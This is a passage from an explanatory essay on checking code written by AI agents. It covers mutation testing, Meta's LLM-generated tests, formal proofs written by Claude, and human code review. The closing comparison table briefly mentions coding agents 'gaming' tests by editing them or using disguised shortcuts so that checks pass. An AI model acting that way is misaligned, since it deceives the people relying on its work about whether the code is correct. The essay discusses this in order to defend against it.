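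Teams may still have to ask for these methods. In *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?*, Luu argues that agents with effective testing techniques make good quality easier to reach than ever. Luu adds that software nonetheless seems to be getting worse, so developers' default ways of working may not serve them well.

### Mutation testing

The methods so far check the program. *Mutation testing* checks the tests, by making small deliberate changes to the program and counting how many of them make a test fail. Testers call each changed program a *mutant*. Some mutants are *equivalent*, meaning that they behave exactly like the original, so no test could catch them. The *mutation score* leaves them out:

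mutation score = mutants caught / (all mutants − equivalent mutants).

The agent's booking site decides whether a new request clashes with an existing booking using this line:

```
return new.room == old.room and new.start == old.start
```

Suppose Room A is taken from 10:00 to 11:00, and the agent has three tests:

- **Test 1:** the site must refuse Room A from 10:00 to 11:00.
- **Test 2:** the site must accept Room A from 11:00 to 12:00.
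- **Test 3:** the site must accept Room B from 10:00 to 11:00.

| Change to the line | Tests that fail |
|---|---|
| The rooms must differ (`!=` in place of the first `==`) | 1 and 3 |
| The start times must differ (`!=` in place of the second `==`) | 1 and 2 |
| `or` in place of `and` | 2 and 3 |
| No check on the room | 3 |
| `old.start == new.start`, the same comparison written the other way round | None, because this mutant is equivalent |

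With Test 1 alone, the score is 2/(5 − 1), or 50%. With all three tests, it is 4/4, or 100%, but the site still accepts a request for 10:30. Changing the existing line can't reveal that it should also have compared the end times.

Tests that expect the wrong behaviour can also score 100%. If the agent adds a test that the site must accept 10:30 to 11:30, the tests still catch all the non-equivalent mutants. If a mutation corrected the comparison, the new test would fail, and the mutation tool would count the correction as a caught mutant.

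A high score does show that the tests detect changes to the code that loose assertions would miss. This makes mutation testing a good way to catch weak checks like Lee's `toBeTruthy()`, which accepts nearly any number. The main drawback is computing time, since the tests have to run again for every mutant. Somebody may also have to work out which surviving mutants are equivalent to the original code.

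### Meta's tests for faults that matter

Meta reduces the work by making fewer mutants and choosing them to resemble faults it worries about. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts from a concern, here privacy. One agent reads about an earlier privacy bug and puts a similar one into the code. Another judges whether the changed code behaves differently. A third writes a test that passes on the original and fails on the changed version. All three ran on Llama 3.1 70B, an older open model.

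The team applied the system to 10,795 classes in apps such as WhatsApp and Instagram. It made 9,095 mutants that the existing tests failed to catch. The agent judged 4,660 of them to be non-equivalent, and the system produced 571 new tests from these.

Of the 571 tests, 277 added no line coverage, but each caught a fault that the existing tests could not. A tool that kept only tests that increased coverage would have discarded them.

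The agent that looked for equivalent mutants was right 79% of the time when it flagged a mutant as equivalent, but it found only 47% of the equivalent ones. Simple preprocessing of the code raised these figures to 95% and 96%. Missing an equivalent mutant mainly wastes effort, because the system then tries to write a test that can't exist.

Engineers at WhatsApp and Messenger accepted 73% of the tests they reviewed and judged 36% to be relevant to privacy. This is good evidence that they found the tests useful, but weaker evidence that the expected results are right, because engineers may accept a plausible, passing test without checking it closely. The instructions to the model also describe the present code as the "correct" version. If that code already leaks private data, the system will write tests that fail if someone fixes the leak.

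#### Tests meant to fail

Meta's later system for catching tests, from Becker and colleagues, looks for faults in a change by comparing the new code with the previous version. The team generated 22,126 tests. The table shows how often each approach produced at least one test that passed on the old code and failed on the new.

| What the tests aim at | Changes with such a test |
|---|---|
| The old code, with no particular goal | 3.6% |
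| Mutants of the old code, made without seeing the change | 1.6% |
| The change itself, on the assumption that it is faulty | 4.0% |
| Ways in which an attempt at the change's purpose could go wrong | 7.9% |

The last approach did best, even though the model had to guess the purpose. This suggests that even a rough statement of intent helps a model find suspicious behaviour. However, most of these failures reflect changes the engineer wanted.

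The team used fixed rules and models to judge which test failures were probably real bugs, so that engineers wouldn't have to review them all. This cut human review by about 70%. The judgements were somewhat informative, because changes that reviewers had rejected received significantly more "real bug" judgements than changes they had accepted.

About a fifth of the cases the team took to engineers were real bugs, but nobody knows how many bugs the system missed or how many its judges wrongly dismissed. The system also uses spare computing capacity overnight and checks only changes that another model rates as risky, so a smaller company might find it costly to copy.

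### Formal proof

A formal proof can cover every input, while tests try only some. In *formal verification*, someone states a property in a precise mathematical language, and a program called a *proof checker* confirms each step of a proof that the code has that property. A model can write the proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it doesn't matter if the model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the agent has to try again. The checker is a small program that people have verified separately, so it doesn't share the model's tendencies.

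Proofs used to take experts years, but they now take much less time. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, working with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The project started from *fuzz tests*, small programs that feed a library large numbers of odd inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude proved that 239 of these programs can't crash, misuse memory or fail an assertion on any input under 64 MB, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The work took a few weeks.

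OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 180 million lines of proofs. No person could read that much, but the checker verifies it automatically. During the work, Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that ordinary fuzz tests had missed.

These guarantees are strong but narrow. EconoTimes notes that they apply to single-threaded programs in a model of Linux on one type of processor, and don't rule out other bugs in the libraries. The property was also unusually easy to choose, since nobody wants a library to crash. For a booking site, not crashing isn't enough, because the site could still give the same room to two groups.

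#### Choosing what to prove

For the booking site, someone has to write down what "refuse overlapping bookings" means. If the agent does this, it might write "no two bookings of a room have the same start time". Its faulty code has this property, so the agent can write a valid proof and the checker will correctly accept it. The proof then contains the same misreading as the agent's original test but looks much more convincing.

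Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, make the same point about a recent success. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 write a formal description of part of the company's software, and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus call this an excellent way to find bugs, but say it doesn't yet show whether the code is correct. They argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the specification and the assumptions.

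The company Succinct found this when it used Claude to verify a cryptographic protocol. In Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, most of the human work went into the formal statements and definitions, which people reviewed over dozens of rounds. For a full protocol, somebody may have to check a thousand lines of Lean, a language for proofs. To help reviewers, Claude prepared a document that put each formal statement next to its meaning in English. Reviewing the statements and definitions was still much easier than checking every argument by hand.

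A public standard can supply much of the property to be proved. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a common compression format, follows the published standard. kirancodes.me describes ten agents that wrote their own implementation of zlib and proved it correct. Somebody still has to translate the standard into formal language, but the standard already defines what the software should do.

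Bugs can also lie outside what a proof covers. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) relays the results of 105 million test runs of a program with proofs in Lean. The runs found no memory errors in the program's own code, but they did find two bugs outside the part that the proofs covered, one of them in the software that runs Lean programs. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the field but warns that people mean very different things by "formally verified". A team that hears the phrase should ask which property was proved and for which part of the system.

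### People who review the code

A person who reads the code can notice almost any kind of mistake, including a misread requirement, but people easily trust code that looks right. Spinellis gives several reasons for this in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*. One is that programmers who change unfamiliar code themselves have to understand it for the change to work, while reviewers who receive a change that has already passed CI can approve it when they only believe they understand it.

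People are also poor judges of their own understanding. In a study Spinellis describes, students overestimated how well they could explain everyday devices such as sewing machines and can openers. He expects the same to happen with algorithms and designs. Less experienced programmers may be at particular risk, because they lack the skill they would need to notice the gaps in their understanding.

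Models make this worse by writing code that looks plausible even when it is wrong. A tired programmer's mistake often looks odd to a colleague, whereas the booking site's comparison of start times is short, tidy and easy to read. Research on automation in other fields has found that people accept a system's wrong suggestions and overlook problems it doesn't flag. A missing test can be overlooked in the same way, since nothing on the screen draws attention to it.

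Spinellis applies general psychology to code review but doesn't measure how many bugs reviewers miss in AI-written code. His argument is still convincing, particularly when agents produce code faster than anybody can read it. He advises reviewers to be more vigilant, which is hard to keep up over hundreds of changes.

It seems more practical to give reviewers a smaller and clearer job. Few people can read 2,000 lines of new code attentively, but most can say whether a room booked until 11:00 is free at 10:30. A program can also list changes to existing tests, skipped tests and replacement packages for reviewers to concentrate on. Meta gave its engineers a job of this kind when it asked whether they had intended a change in behaviour, because the answer depended on information that they had and the model lacked.

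### Which remedy suits which problem

The table gives rough ratings of how well each remedy deals with four problems. Most ratings are based on how the remedy works, because few studies have compared the remedies directly.

| Remedy | Misread requirement | Coding slip | Weak assertions | Gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written from the requirement in a new session | Some help | Good | Some help | Little help if the coding agent can edit them |
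| Separate evaluator agent | Some help, if it has the original request | Good for what it tries | Some help | Some help, but it may accept an excuse |
| Tests that the coding agent can't see | Depends on who wrote them | Good | Depends on who wrote them | Very good |
| Expected results approved by a person | Very good for the cases listed | Good for the cases listed | Good | Good, if the agent can't edit them |
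| Conformance suite or older program | Very good for what it covers | Very good for what it covers | Good | Good, if the new code can't call the old program |
| Properties checked on random inputs | Good, if the property doesn't repeat the misreading | Very good | Good | Good |
| Mutation testing | No help | Good for later slips, little help with present ones | Very good | Exposes easy tests, but not wrong expected results |
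| Formal proof | No help if the property repeats the misreading | Complete for the property proved | Replaces the assertions | Good, if the agent can't change the property |
| Code review by a person | Some help | Some help | Some help | Good for edited tests, less so for disguised shortcuts |
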